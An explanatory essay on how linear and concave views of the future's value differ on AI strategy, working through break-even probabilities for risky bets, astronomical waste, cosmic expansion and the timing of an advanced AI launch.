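# Where linear and concave views of the future's value still disagree about AI strategy

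## What do linear and concave views of the future claim, and why do both usually advise care with AI?

Linear and concave views differ on how the value of the future depends on its size. A civilisation from Earth might stay in one solar system permanently, or it might spread to other stars and use a large part of the reachable universe. People can agree that both futures would be good but disagree about how much better the larger one would be. On a linear view, a future with twice the resources put to good use is twice as good. On a concave view, each further unit of well-used resources adds less value than the one before.

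For most of history, whether the future's value is linear or concave was a question for philosophers, since nobody's choices affected how many galaxies would be settled. Advanced AI makes it more practical. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do) as one of the moments after which a distribution of power or a set of values might become effectively permanent. It also lists a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals as one way humanity could lose its future. How fast to build such systems, and how much risk to accept for the chance of a better future, seem to depend a good deal on which view is right, yet people on both sides usually advise caution.

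### Expected value

Both views need a way to deal with uncertainty. The usual one is expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, give the example of a donor who can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The safe option saves 1 life in expectation and the gamble saves 10, so the rule favours the gamble, even though the gamble will most likely save nobody. They defend this partly by considering what the people in danger would want. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option would rescue one of them at random. Each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving if the rescuer plays safe and a 1% chance if the rescuer gambles, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble.

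That argument assumes that the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian acknowledge that this is a claim about value that goes beyond the expected value rule. The rule is a way to combine probabilities with values, whatever those values are, so someone with a concave view can follow it and choose differently.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses the example of a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If value is proportional to money, the gamble is worth 50 and the sure thing 40, so a linear chooser gambles. If value goes with the square root of money, the sure thing is worth about 6.3 and the gamble 5, so a concave chooser takes the $40. Both maximise expected value. Most people are closer to the concave chooser with their own money because, as the essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* puts it, money matters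 more to someone who has less of it. It doesn't follow that the value of whole futures is also concave, since a person can be concave about their wages and still linear about the world.

A different kind of caution can lead to the same choice. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes someone for whom each unit of a good adds the same value, but who still prefers 30 units for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing, because their decision rule gives bad outcomes extra weight. This person is averse to risk in value itself and does not maximize expected value, whereas someone with a concave view still does.

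### Three shapes of value

Let *x* be the share of accessible resources that a civilisation puts to good use, where accessible resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Three simple formulas, each scaled to equal 1 when *x* is 1, show the main possibilities:

- Linear: V(x) = x
- Square root (concave, with no ceiling): V(x) = √x
- Bounded (concave, with a ceiling): V(x) = (1 − e^(−kx)) / (1 − e^(−k))

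In the bounded formula, the term e^(−kx) shrinks towards zero as *x* grows, so value levels off, and *k* sets how soon. Forethought uses the same curve for an AI system's attitude to wealth, but without the denominator, which only rescales the curve. The values below use *k* = 100.

| View | 1% of accessible resources | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Square root | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1 |
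| Bounded (k = 100) | 0.63 | 0.99995 | 1 |

If civilisation stops at a tenth of the resources, it loses 90% of the possible value on the linear view and almost none on this bounded view. The loss under the square root falls in between, and value there still grows without limit as resources increase.

The table makes the large assumption that every unit of resources is used equally well. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the best uses of resources are plausibly far better, per unit, than almost any others. If so, on a linear view even a universe full of free and happy people could fall well short of what was possible.

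### What the numbers mean

Moorhouse and MacAskill also define a scale on which extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. Values in between are defined by gambles. For example, a future has value 0.3, on someone's view, if they would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future full of suffering can have a value below 0.

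So the scale records how much risk of extinction a person would accept to trade a given future for the best one. That makes it demanding. Giving a pleasant future a value below one half means that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having the pleasant future for sure. The scale also doesn't fit every moral outlook, since it requires a person to compare any two prospects consistently. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it can still represent many non-consequentialist views, on which the right act is not always the one with the best results.

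Their main test case is common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have many cultures to choose from, bargaining has replaced war, science still advances, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. The society lasts, but it uses only about one solar system's resources, out of the roughly 10^22 star systems that Forethought estimates are accessible.

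On the linear view, common-sense utopia has a value of about 10^-22. A concave view raises that value less than one might expect. The square root of 10^-22 is 10^-11, or one part in a hundred billion. The bounded curve in the table gives an even lower value, about 10^-20, because its ceiling is so high that the curve is nearly straight at the bottom, where common-sense utopia sits. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a bounded view that takes common-sense utopia seriously gives it a value of 0.8. To produce that value, the formula needs a *k* of about 1.6 × 10^22, which would make every entry in the bounded row of the table round to 1. A concave view must have a very low ceiling, by cosmic standards, to match common sense about a society of this size.

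### Why people hold each view

Total utilitarians believe that the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so they tend to hold linear views. Twice the matter and energy can support twice as many equally happy lives, which doubles the sum, even though extra resources given to a fixed number of people would eventually stop doing them much good.

The step isn't quite forced. Forethought describes a bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then passes the sum through a function with a ceiling:

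V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person *i* in outcome *o*, and *f* always rises but never passes a fixed limit. The drawback is that the value of one part of the world depends on what exists elsewhere. How much it matters to create a happy society today depends on how many happy societies there have already been, in ancient times or around distant stars. Forethought finds it absurd that such facts should affect what we do today. These facts can also make a bounded view behave quite differently in a very large universe.

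By ordinary intuition, common-sense utopia is worth far more than either the linear or the square-root figure. Forethought's researchers report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no possible future is good enough to justify trading a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This implies that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.001 on the scale above, and most people would probably put it much higher. The linear figure is below 0.001 by a factor of 10^19, and the square-root figure by a factor of a hundred million.

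A defender of the linear view can answer that intuition is a poor guide to numbers this large. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian similarly say that people undercount lives saved because they find it hard to grasp how much more is at stake as the numbers grow. This is a fair reply to an intuition about 10^22 star systems, but it is less convincing for small numbers, where the intuition persists. Suppose the choice is between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view the gamble has twice the expected value, but many people would still think it reckless, even though twenty is easy to picture.

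### Instrumental caution

People with linear views still mostly favor caution about AI, because avoiding risk raises expected value. This instrumental caution doesn't require disliking risk for its own sake. The most important risk here is existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes, concluded that for utilitarians with no aversion to risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

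Both views usually advise care partly because a catastrophe would destroy so much value. Suppose a choice would bring new medicines a few years earlier but raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that survivors would on average put 1% of accessible resources to good use. On a linear view, the expected loss is 10^-8 of the value of the best feasible future. That is a hundred trillion times the value of common-sense utopia, and far more than any medicine could add. On a bounded view that gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, the expected loss is at most one millionth of the value of the best feasible future. This is serious, but a large enough benefit to living people might conceivably make up for it. The linear view is therefore more cautious when the choice is between safety and benefits of ordinary size.

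Survival also keeps later chances open, because a society that turns down a dangerous AI project this decade can often take up a safer version later. Survival matters on both views, but for somewhat different reasons. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, the surviving society may already have most of what there is to gain. On a linear view, a society that will never leave its solar system is worth almost nothing compared with what is possible, so survival is valuable mainly because the society or its descendants might go on to do something much larger.

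Waiting also gives people time to learn. Suppose an AI project has a 50% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance after twenty years of safety research, and that failure means extinction. Waiting is better if the chance of surviving those twenty years is above five in six, ignoring any resources that move out of reach during the delay. Time also helps people decide what to do with success. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and international agreements that would slow the development of general AI and give humanity longer to deliberate. If the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think likely, a linear view gives strong reason to find out what they are before anyone makes a permanent choice.

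People also have reason to distrust their own calculations when these favour something drastic. If ten groups could each launch a harmful project alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A single decision-maker who compares many plans has a milder form of the same problem, since the plan that looks best by a wide margin is often the one whose estimate contains the largest mistake. Pettigrew's paper shows that combining a risk-averse decision rule with total utilitarian values can imply that we should hasten human extinction, and he expects many readers to conclude that one of the assumptions is wrong.

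All of these reasons depend on facts, and they can stop applying. Waiting is no safer if the background risk, the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from other causes, is high enough. Later chances may disappear if somebody else is about to settle the world's future permanently. Research can stop producing anything new, and an estimate that looked suspicious can hold up after years of checking. Safety can also require giving up too much of the future's value. Forethought imagines a world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. The expected value is 99% of what a safe and free future would be worth without that government and 95% with it, so instrumental caution favours taking the risk.

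Suppose there is no longer any reason to wait, and the choice is between keeping common-sense utopia at its present size forever and gambling it on something vastly larger. Someone with a linear view would protect almost nothing by refusing the gamble, but someone who gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 would be risking most of what they care about by accepting it.

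## Which gambles still divide them once the ordinary reasons for care are counted?

People with linear and concave views disagree about that gamble but would agree about many others. We can use a short calculation to tell which are which.

Suppose a safe option secures a share *s* of accessible resources, all of it well used. A bold bet, meaning a choice that gives up a fairly secure good outcome for a chance of a much larger one, wins a bigger share *b* with probability *p* and otherwise wins nothing. Let u(r) be the value of a share *r*, with u(0) = 0. The safe option is worth u(s) and the bet is worth p × u(b), so someone who maximises expected value takes the bet when

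p > u(s) / u(b)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which the two options are equally good. On a linear view it is s/b.

The bet needs a higher probability of success, *p*, to be worth taking on a concave view than on a linear one. A concave curve that starts at zero lies above the straight line from zero to *u(b)*, so a share a tenth the size of *b* has more than a tenth of *b*'s value. Both views refuse the bet if *p* is below *s/b* and take it if *p* is above *u(s)/u(b)*. Between the two, someone with a linear view bets and someone with a concave view doesn't, never the reverse.

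The table gives the break-even probability for three choices. Its last row uses a bounded curve, u(r) = r/(r + 0.01), which reaches half its ceiling when a civilisation has 1% of accessible resources.

| View | 10% for certain, or a chance of 100% | 60% for certain, or a chance of 100% | 0.001% for certain, or a chance of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Square root | 32% | 77% | 32% |
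| Bounded, r/(r + 0.01) | 92% | 99% | 10% |

Someone with the linear view would take a 20% chance of everything over a guaranteed tenth, but someone with either concave view would not. If the chance were 50%, someone who values resources by their square root would also take it, but someone with the bounded view still would not. The prizes in the last column have the same ratio as those in the first, but there the bounded view gives almost the same answer as the linear one, because both prizes are small enough to sit on the nearly straight part of its curve. To predict which gambles someone would take, we therefore need to know where their curve bends as well as that it is concave.

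### Two refinements

Failure need not mean getting nothing. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) considers a person who can stay where they are or gamble on ending up better or worse off, and reads their attitude to risk from probability thresholds. In the same spirit, if a failed bet still leaves a share *f*, the break-even probability becomes

(u(s) − u(f)) / (u(b) − u(f))

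With *s* at 10%, *b* at 100% and *f* at 5%, the break-even probability is about 5% on the linear view, 12% under the square root and 48% on the bounded view. All three are well below the figures in the table, and the linear and square-root views are only seven percentage points apart. Failure can also be worse than extinction, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison of a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one, and this raises every break-even probability.

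The other refinement concerns how sharply value levels off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares the gains from AI-driven growth with the loss from extinction, using a standard economic curve whose curvature is set by a number θ. When θ is above 1, the curve has a ceiling, and even extreme abundance is much less likely to make up for the risk. If we apply the same family of curves to shares of resources, with θ below 1 and a zero share worth 0, the break-even probability is (s/b)^(1−θ). For a choice between a secure tenth of resources and a gamble on all of them, this probability is 10% when θ is 0 (the linear view), 32% when θ is 0.5 (the square root) and 79% when θ is 0.9.

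The paper warns about taking θ from economic data. Its formula assumes that the same θ describes both how a typical person spreads consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity would accept, and there's no obvious reason why these should match. How people save for retirement seems to be weak evidence about how much value a second galaxy would add to the future.

### Choices about survival alone

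Some choices change only the probability of survival. Suppose a laboratory can release an AI system this year, with an 85% chance that humanity survives, or test it for longer and raise the chance to 90%. The survivors would have the same future either way. If that future has value *v*, the options are worth 0.85*v* and 0.90*v*. The longer test is better for any positive *v*, so the shape of the value curve and the size of the future don't affect the choice.

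Experimental economists rely on the same fact. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, describe experiments that pay people in points, where each point raises the chance of winning the larger of two money prizes. Set the value of the larger prize to 1 and the smaller to 0, and expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

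This holds however the person feels about money. Even someone who hates financial gambles should just try to collect as many points as possible.

Real people only partly behaved this way. In sealed-bid auctions for money, participants bid more than a risk-neutral bidder would, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. The excess grew by about 11 cents for each extra dollar the item was worth to them. When newcomers played for points instead, that figure fell to about 5 cents, and to under 1 cent when they came back for a second round. People who had already played for dollars hardly changed, which Berg and colleagues attribute to the lasting effect of earlier experience. People might similarly bring a general taste for caution or boldness into an argument about survival odds, where it has no bearing on which option is better.

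The result does require the surviving futures to be the same. Forethought has a useful way to split up the effect of an action. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with P₀ and K₀ for what happens otherwise. The gain from the action is

(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀)

Forethought calls the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. If the action leaves the surviving future unchanged, the second term is zero and only the chance of survival matters.

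Suppose a safe path has a 90% chance of survival and ends with a tenth of accessible resources, while a bold path has a 50% chance of survival and ends with all of them. On a linear view, switching to the bold path loses 0.04 from the lower chance of survival and gains 0.45 from the larger share of resources. On the bounded view in the table, rescaled so that having all the resources is worth 1, the switch loses 0.37 and gains 0.04. People who hold these two views can agree about every probability and still choose different paths, because they disagree about how much better the larger future is.

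### A certain share and a chance of the whole

A plan that "secures 60% of the future" might guarantee people with good values control of 60% of accessible resources, or give them a 60% chance of controlling everything. Both are worth 0.6 on a linear view, so someone who holds that view can easily miss the ambiguity. On a concave view where value is the square root of the share controlled, the guaranteed share is worth 0.77, while the chance is still worth only 0.6.

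Suppose a new plan has a 70% chance of securing everything and a 30% chance of securing nothing. If the current plan guarantees a 60% share, someone with a linear view should switch and someone with either concave view shouldn't. If the current plan instead has a 60% chance of securing everything and a 40% chance of securing nothing, all of them should switch, because the new plan has a better chance of securing everything.

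Which description fits the real future depends partly on politics. Forethought thinks that different groups may end up with different parts of space, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, and that individuals may split their own resources between selfish and moral aims. In that case, partial shares are common and the linear and concave views can still disagree. If one set of values is likely to win everything, most percentages refer to the chance of winning rather than a share of the future, and much of the disagreement disappears.

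### What the safe path can still achieve

The calculations so far assume that a society which chooses safety will stay at the same share forever. Instrumental caution is largely based on the hope that it won't. Let *c* be the chance that the safe path later reaches the larger share anyway. The break-even probability is then

c + (1 − c) × u(s)/u(b)

For a secure tenth against everything, this gives:

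| Chance that the safe path later reaches 100% | Linear | Square root | Bounded, r/(r + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 32% | 92% |
| 50% | 55% | 66% | 96% |
| 90% | 91% | 93% | 99% |

Every break-even probability rises, and the gap between any two views shrinks in proportion to 1 − *c*. A bet with a 50% chance of success looks good on both the linear and square-root views when the safe path is stuck at a tenth. It looks bad on both when the safe path has an even chance of reaching everything later. (If the safe path has its own risk of extinction, all the figures in the table should be multiplied by its chance of survival.)

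So a lot depends on *c*. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. Forethought takes this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve about 90%. If so, *c* would be close to 1 for any decent and lasting society, and hardly any gamble would divide the two views.

Forethought doubts it, and I think there is good reason for doubt even without its example of an immortal dictator who might learn what is morally best and not care.

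Ordinary voters could also decide that they're content with one solar system, and early decisions about who owns what in space could be very hard to reverse. Policy can raise *c* to some extent. For example, Forethought proposes that major treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings should expire unless governments renew them, which would let later generations choose again.

### Twenty times the size

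The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the gamble on a utopia twenty times the size, used earlier as a test of intuition. It comes from Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. MacAskill had objected to the tiny value that a linear view gives common-sense utopia. Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, asked whether his real objection was to tiny chances of enormous payoffs. MacAskill replied that it went further, and offered this gamble as one that still seemed problematic to accept even though its chance of success is 10%.

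The break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%, on the linear view and about 22% under the square root, so a 10% chance is worth taking on the linear view but not under the square root. Mild curvature is enough to make the gamble not worth taking. In the family of curves with θ, any value above about 0.23 does so. On a bounded view that gives common-sense utopia 0.8 of the maximum, the break-even probability is about 80%.

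The bounded curve in the tables, by contrast, bends at around 1% of accessible resources. Twenty solar systems are far less than that, so the curve's break-even probability is 5% to many decimal places, and someone with that view should take MacAskill's gamble. Linear views disagree about this gamble with concave views that bend at the scale of a few solar systems, or at every scale as the square root does.

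People might also refuse the gamble for reasons unrelated to whether value is linear or concave. In the same discussion, Lukas Gloor said that common-sense utopia appeals to him because it ensures continuity for existing people, many of whom don't have goals that need vast resources. A cleaner test would let everyone now alive live out a full life before the gamble took effect. Some readers may also doubt that a happy society with billions of years ahead of it would never grow. If they give it a 5.3% chance of safely reaching the larger size later, the linear break-even probability is 10% by the formula above, and any higher chance of that growth makes refusal the better choice on the linear view too.

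MacAskill says that views on which value diminishes are also "really problematic" and that he has no positive view he is excited about, so he doesn't treat the case as proof of concavity.

Someone in that position could average across the views they find plausible. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person with equal confidence in three views, a linear one that gives common-sense utopia almost no value and two that give it 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future. The average is about 0.53, so this person would need at least a 53% chance of the best feasible future before gambling. But this averaging assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption because it implies that when astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought,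 everyone should have cut the weight of the linear view by a similar factor. The methods they find more plausible give the linear view more weight, which makes the person more willing to gamble.

### Three cases that might fall in the gap

One gamble that might still divide them is hurrying to avoid wasting cosmic resources. A delay loses only a small fraction of the resources we could reach. If waiting would lose one part in a million, someone with a linear view should hurry only if this adds less than about one in a million to the risk of catastrophe. For someone who values the future by the square root of its resources, the limit is half that. The two views therefore disagree only if the loss from delay is permanent and the fraction lost is between about one and two times the risk that hurrying adds.

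When a good future is staked on a tiny chance of a vast one, the two futures' shares are extremely far apart, so the gap between the linear and concave views can be enormous. On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is far above the probability needed to justify risking common-sense utopia. This case requires a safe future that is good but will stay small, with no better opportunity later.

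The remaining candidate is seizing decisive control instead of sharing it. The two views disagree about this gamble only if two conditions hold. First, sharing must give each side a dependable portion of the resources, because concavity makes no difference if sharing offers only a chance of the whole. Second, trying to take control must secure more well-used resources on average than sharing would, which is far from guaranteed. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that groups with different values may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. Where this is right, people with linear and concave views should both prefer to share.

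## Is lost time ever worth extra risk on a linear view?

A linear view seems to give a strong reason to hurry. Stars are burning now with nobody using their light, so each year before humanity spreads into space wastes an enormous amount of possible value. Nick Bostrom estimated this loss in 2003, in what philosophers now call the astronomical waste argument.

### From stars to lives

Bostrom begins with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to hold about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might surround each star with computers that run on its light, and he puts their output at 10^42 operations per second. A human brain, on a typical estimate, performs 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and he assumes that simulating a person's surroundings would add little to that. The rest is arithmetic:

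- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 people alive at once

If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives per second. Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that computers could support people. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10^23 people at a time, and gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

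The argument assumes that the missing lives would have been worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life in the far future counts as much as one today. It doesn't require utilitarianism, and Bostrom thinks even these assumptions are stronger than he needs. For example, even if diversity matters and has diminishing returns, the loss would still be huge if some other large part of value kept adding up. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, no part of value adds up indefinitely, so someone who holds that view could regard the loss of even 10^29 lives as trivial.

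Bostrom concludes that people with linear views should not push technology forward as fast as they can, because a delay loses only the lives that would have been lived during it, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all future lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

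We can turn this into a break-even figure. One percentage point spread over 10 million years is

0.01 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10^-9

or one in a billion per year. That is the share of the total that a year of delay would lose if the resources stayed usable for a billion years. Because Bostrom says "over" 10 million years, one in a billion is the most that a year of delay could cost on his reckoning. On a linear view, bringing the settlement of space forward by ten years is worth it only if this adds less than about one in a hundred million to the risk of catastrophe. The number of lives per second makes no difference to this limit, since it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

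### The share lost each year

Bostrom counts starlight that goes to waste. The expansion of the universe causes a second loss, because the space between groups of galaxies is growing at an accelerating rate and a ship that leaves next year will be unable to reach some galaxies that it could have reached by leaving today. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calculates how fast this happens. A signal sent now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year, and volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about

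3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. In absolute terms it is about three galaxies a year.

*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives nearly the same radius, 16.6 billion light years, and treats it as a limit on travel. Any delay shortens the reachable distance by however far light could have travelled in that time. A year of safety research on Earth therefore reduces reach about as much as a year spent refitting ships early in the voyage.

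Ord's figure is about a fifth of Bostrom's upper limit. The two losses are different, so someone could add them, but the total would still be close to one in a billion. It may well be lower, because Ord expects that a civilisation could support most of its lives in the very distant future, after the groups of galaxies have become isolated from one another in about 150 billion years. If so, the starlight wasted this year is less than a billionth of the whole.

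In his earlier book, *The precipice* (2020), Ord considers whether the receding galaxies should push humanity toward a "grand strategy of haste". He rejects the idea because the proportion of galaxies lost is what matters. On his figures, a delay is worthwhile if each year of it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. An equal improvement in what the civilisation would achieve in each galaxy would also justify the delay, so time spent finding the best uses of resources could easily be worth the loss.

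A delay could also be worthwhile if it led to faster ships. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that humanity could reach 116 million galaxies by launching at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% of it, and 4.13 billion at 99%. The number rises steeply with speed partly because the probes in their model coast and slow down as space expands. A civilisation that launches at 50% of light speed instead of 80% loses about 85% of the galaxies it could have reached. Armstrong and Sandberg don't estimate the yearly loss from delay, but by Ord's estimates, a delay would have to last around ten billion years to lose that large a share.

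Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest that preparing the launch could take only a few decades once the technology exists. In their design, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years to build solar collectors. Sending small self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy then takes no more than about six hours of the Sun's output. But an AI breakthrough a year earlier saves a full year only if nothing else delays the launch, such as a political dispute over who may settle what.

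These estimates of reach all assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no fixed limit to what we could reach, and this loss from delay would shrink or vanish.

### Rivals for the same galaxies

Delay could lead to greater losses if other civilisations are expanding too. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that early starters have a large advantage, and that even a civilisation with no use for distant galaxies might claim them out of fear of what others would do there.

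Suppose humanity and a rival expand towards each other at close to the speed of light, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If humanity starts a year later, the meeting point moves half a light year closer to Earth. If rivals surround us, with meeting points *d* light years away in every direction, each year of delay loses roughly 1.5/*d* of what we would have reached. If *d* is a billion light years, that is about one part in 700 million, several times Ord's figure. In a more crowded universe, the meeting points might be as close as NGC 300, which *A causal limit* gives as the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, about 6 million light years away. The loss is then one part in 4 million per year. This is a thousand times the loss in an empty universe, but avoiding it would still justify only a very small extra risk.

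Nobody knows what *d* is. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a deliberately simple model by the astronomer David Kipping. The model depends on how often galaxies produce self-copying probes, how fast the probes spread and when they first appear. Any figure for how often galaxies produce them is close to guesswork. The empty sky is some evidence that *d* is large, since Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago.

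On a linear view, resources can also still have value when somebody else gets them. If rivals would use a galaxy half as well as we would, losing it to them is half as bad as losing it entirely. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that if there are no rivals, humanity has even more reason to protect its future, because the reachable universe would otherwise stay empty.

### How narrow the disagreement is

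Let ε be the share of resources that a delay would lose, and let δ be the proportion by which hurrying cuts the chance of survival. Hurrying is worth it when

δ < 1 − V(1 − ε) / V(1)

For small losses, the right-hand side is about ε on a linear view and ε/2 under the square root. On the bounded view used earlier, r/(r + 0.01), it is about ε/100. With Ord's estimates of the loss, the largest acceptable cut in the chance of survival is:

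| Delay avoided | Linear | Square root | Bounded, r/(r + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 500 billion |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |

For a delay of one year, the linear and square-root views disagree only if hurrying adds a risk between one in 10 billion and one in 5 billion. In that range, someone with the linear view hurries and someone with the square-root view waits. The linear and bounded views disagree over a range that is wider in relative terms but also ends at one in 5 billion, above which everyone waits.

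No one can estimate the risk from an AI project that precisely. Suppose an adviser is 99.9% sure that skipping a year of tests is harmless, but thinks that otherwise it would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The expected increase in risk is one in a million, five thousand times the linear limit. Real forecasts are so imprecise that the disagreement would matter only if the delay lasted millions of years.

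The bounded column also assumes that the survivors would otherwise use everything they could reach. If they were going to use only a tiny share, they would be on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the limit would be close to the linear one.

### When waiting is dangerous too

There are stronger reasons to hurry than the starlight lost by waiting. Bostrom (2026) argues that speed matters to people alive now who might otherwise die before the benefits arrive. Speed can also matter for survival, because humanity faces background risk for as long as it waits. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 per year. Even a natural risk near that limit would be more than five thousand times the yearly cosmic loss Ord estimates, and many people think the risk from war and engineered diseases is far higher.

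A simple model shows how to balance these dangers. Let *b* be the yearly background risk and a(t) the chance that an advanced AI system causes extinction if humanity launches it in year *t*. Assume that safety research lowers a(t) over time, and that a successful launch ends the background risk for good. Humanity then has to survive the wait and also the launch, so the overall chance of survival is

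S(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − a(t))

Another year of waiting lowers the AI risk but exposes humanity to another year of background risk. The exposure matters only to the extent that the AI launch would have gone well. Survival is therefore greatest when

yearly fall in a(t) = b × (1 − a(t))

While AI risk is falling faster than this, it is better to keep waiting.

Suppose background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk starts at 10% and falls at a continuous rate of a tenth a year. The condition becomes 0.1 × a = 0.001 × (1 − a), which holds when the AI risk, a, is just under 1%, after about 23 years. Launching at once gives a 90% chance of survival, and waiting 23 years raises that to 96.7%. Waiting a century would cut the AI risk to almost zero, but the accumulated background risk would bring the chance of survival back down to 90.5%.

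So far the model compares only chances of survival, so it contains no value curve. To include the galaxies lost during the wait, we can add one in 5 billion to *b* on a linear view, half as much under the square root, and about a hundredth as much as on the linear view if value is bounded. In the example, this makes the best launch date about a minute earlier on the linear view and half a minute earlier under the square root. The table gives the best waiting time for other levels of background risk, with everything else the same.

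| Yearly background risk | Linear | Square root | Bounded, r/(r + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| 1 in 870,000 | 91 years | 91 years | 91 years |
| None | 177 years | 184 years | 223 years |

The three views give noticeably different launch dates only when there is no background risk, and even then someone with a linear view waits 177 years, by which time the AI risk has fallen to two in a billion. If research stopped making AI safer before then, and launching remained the only way to reach the stars, people with all three views would want to launch as soon as progress stopped, because each loses something by waiting longer.

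The answer depends much more on the facts. A government that fears for its own survival may face a yearly risk of 1% while humanity as a whole faces 0.1%. That government would launch its AI after a year, with AI risk still at 9%, although the world would do better to wait another 22 years. The model also treats every success as equally good and every failure as worthless. The assumption about failures would be too harsh if the AI systems that replaced us had value of their own.

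The answer also depends on the assumption that AI risk falls with calendar time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin by assuming instead that the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If a society has to pass through a dangerous level with a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 9.5% if it takes 100 years and about 4.9% if it takes 50. Moving faster is then safer, even if the faster society faces a higher yearly risk for a while. To illustrate, they imagine resetting the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

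They acknowledge limits to this result. If risk never falls towards zero at higher levels of technology, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The result also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology can advance faster but protective policies and tools improve only with time, so a large enough acceleration makes survival impossible when it would otherwise have been possible. AI development is more like this example if safety research needs years of testing that money and computing power can't shorten. They also consider risks that come from the act of developing a technology. If each new development carries a fixed risk however quickly the next one follows, bringing them all forward doesn't change the total risk.

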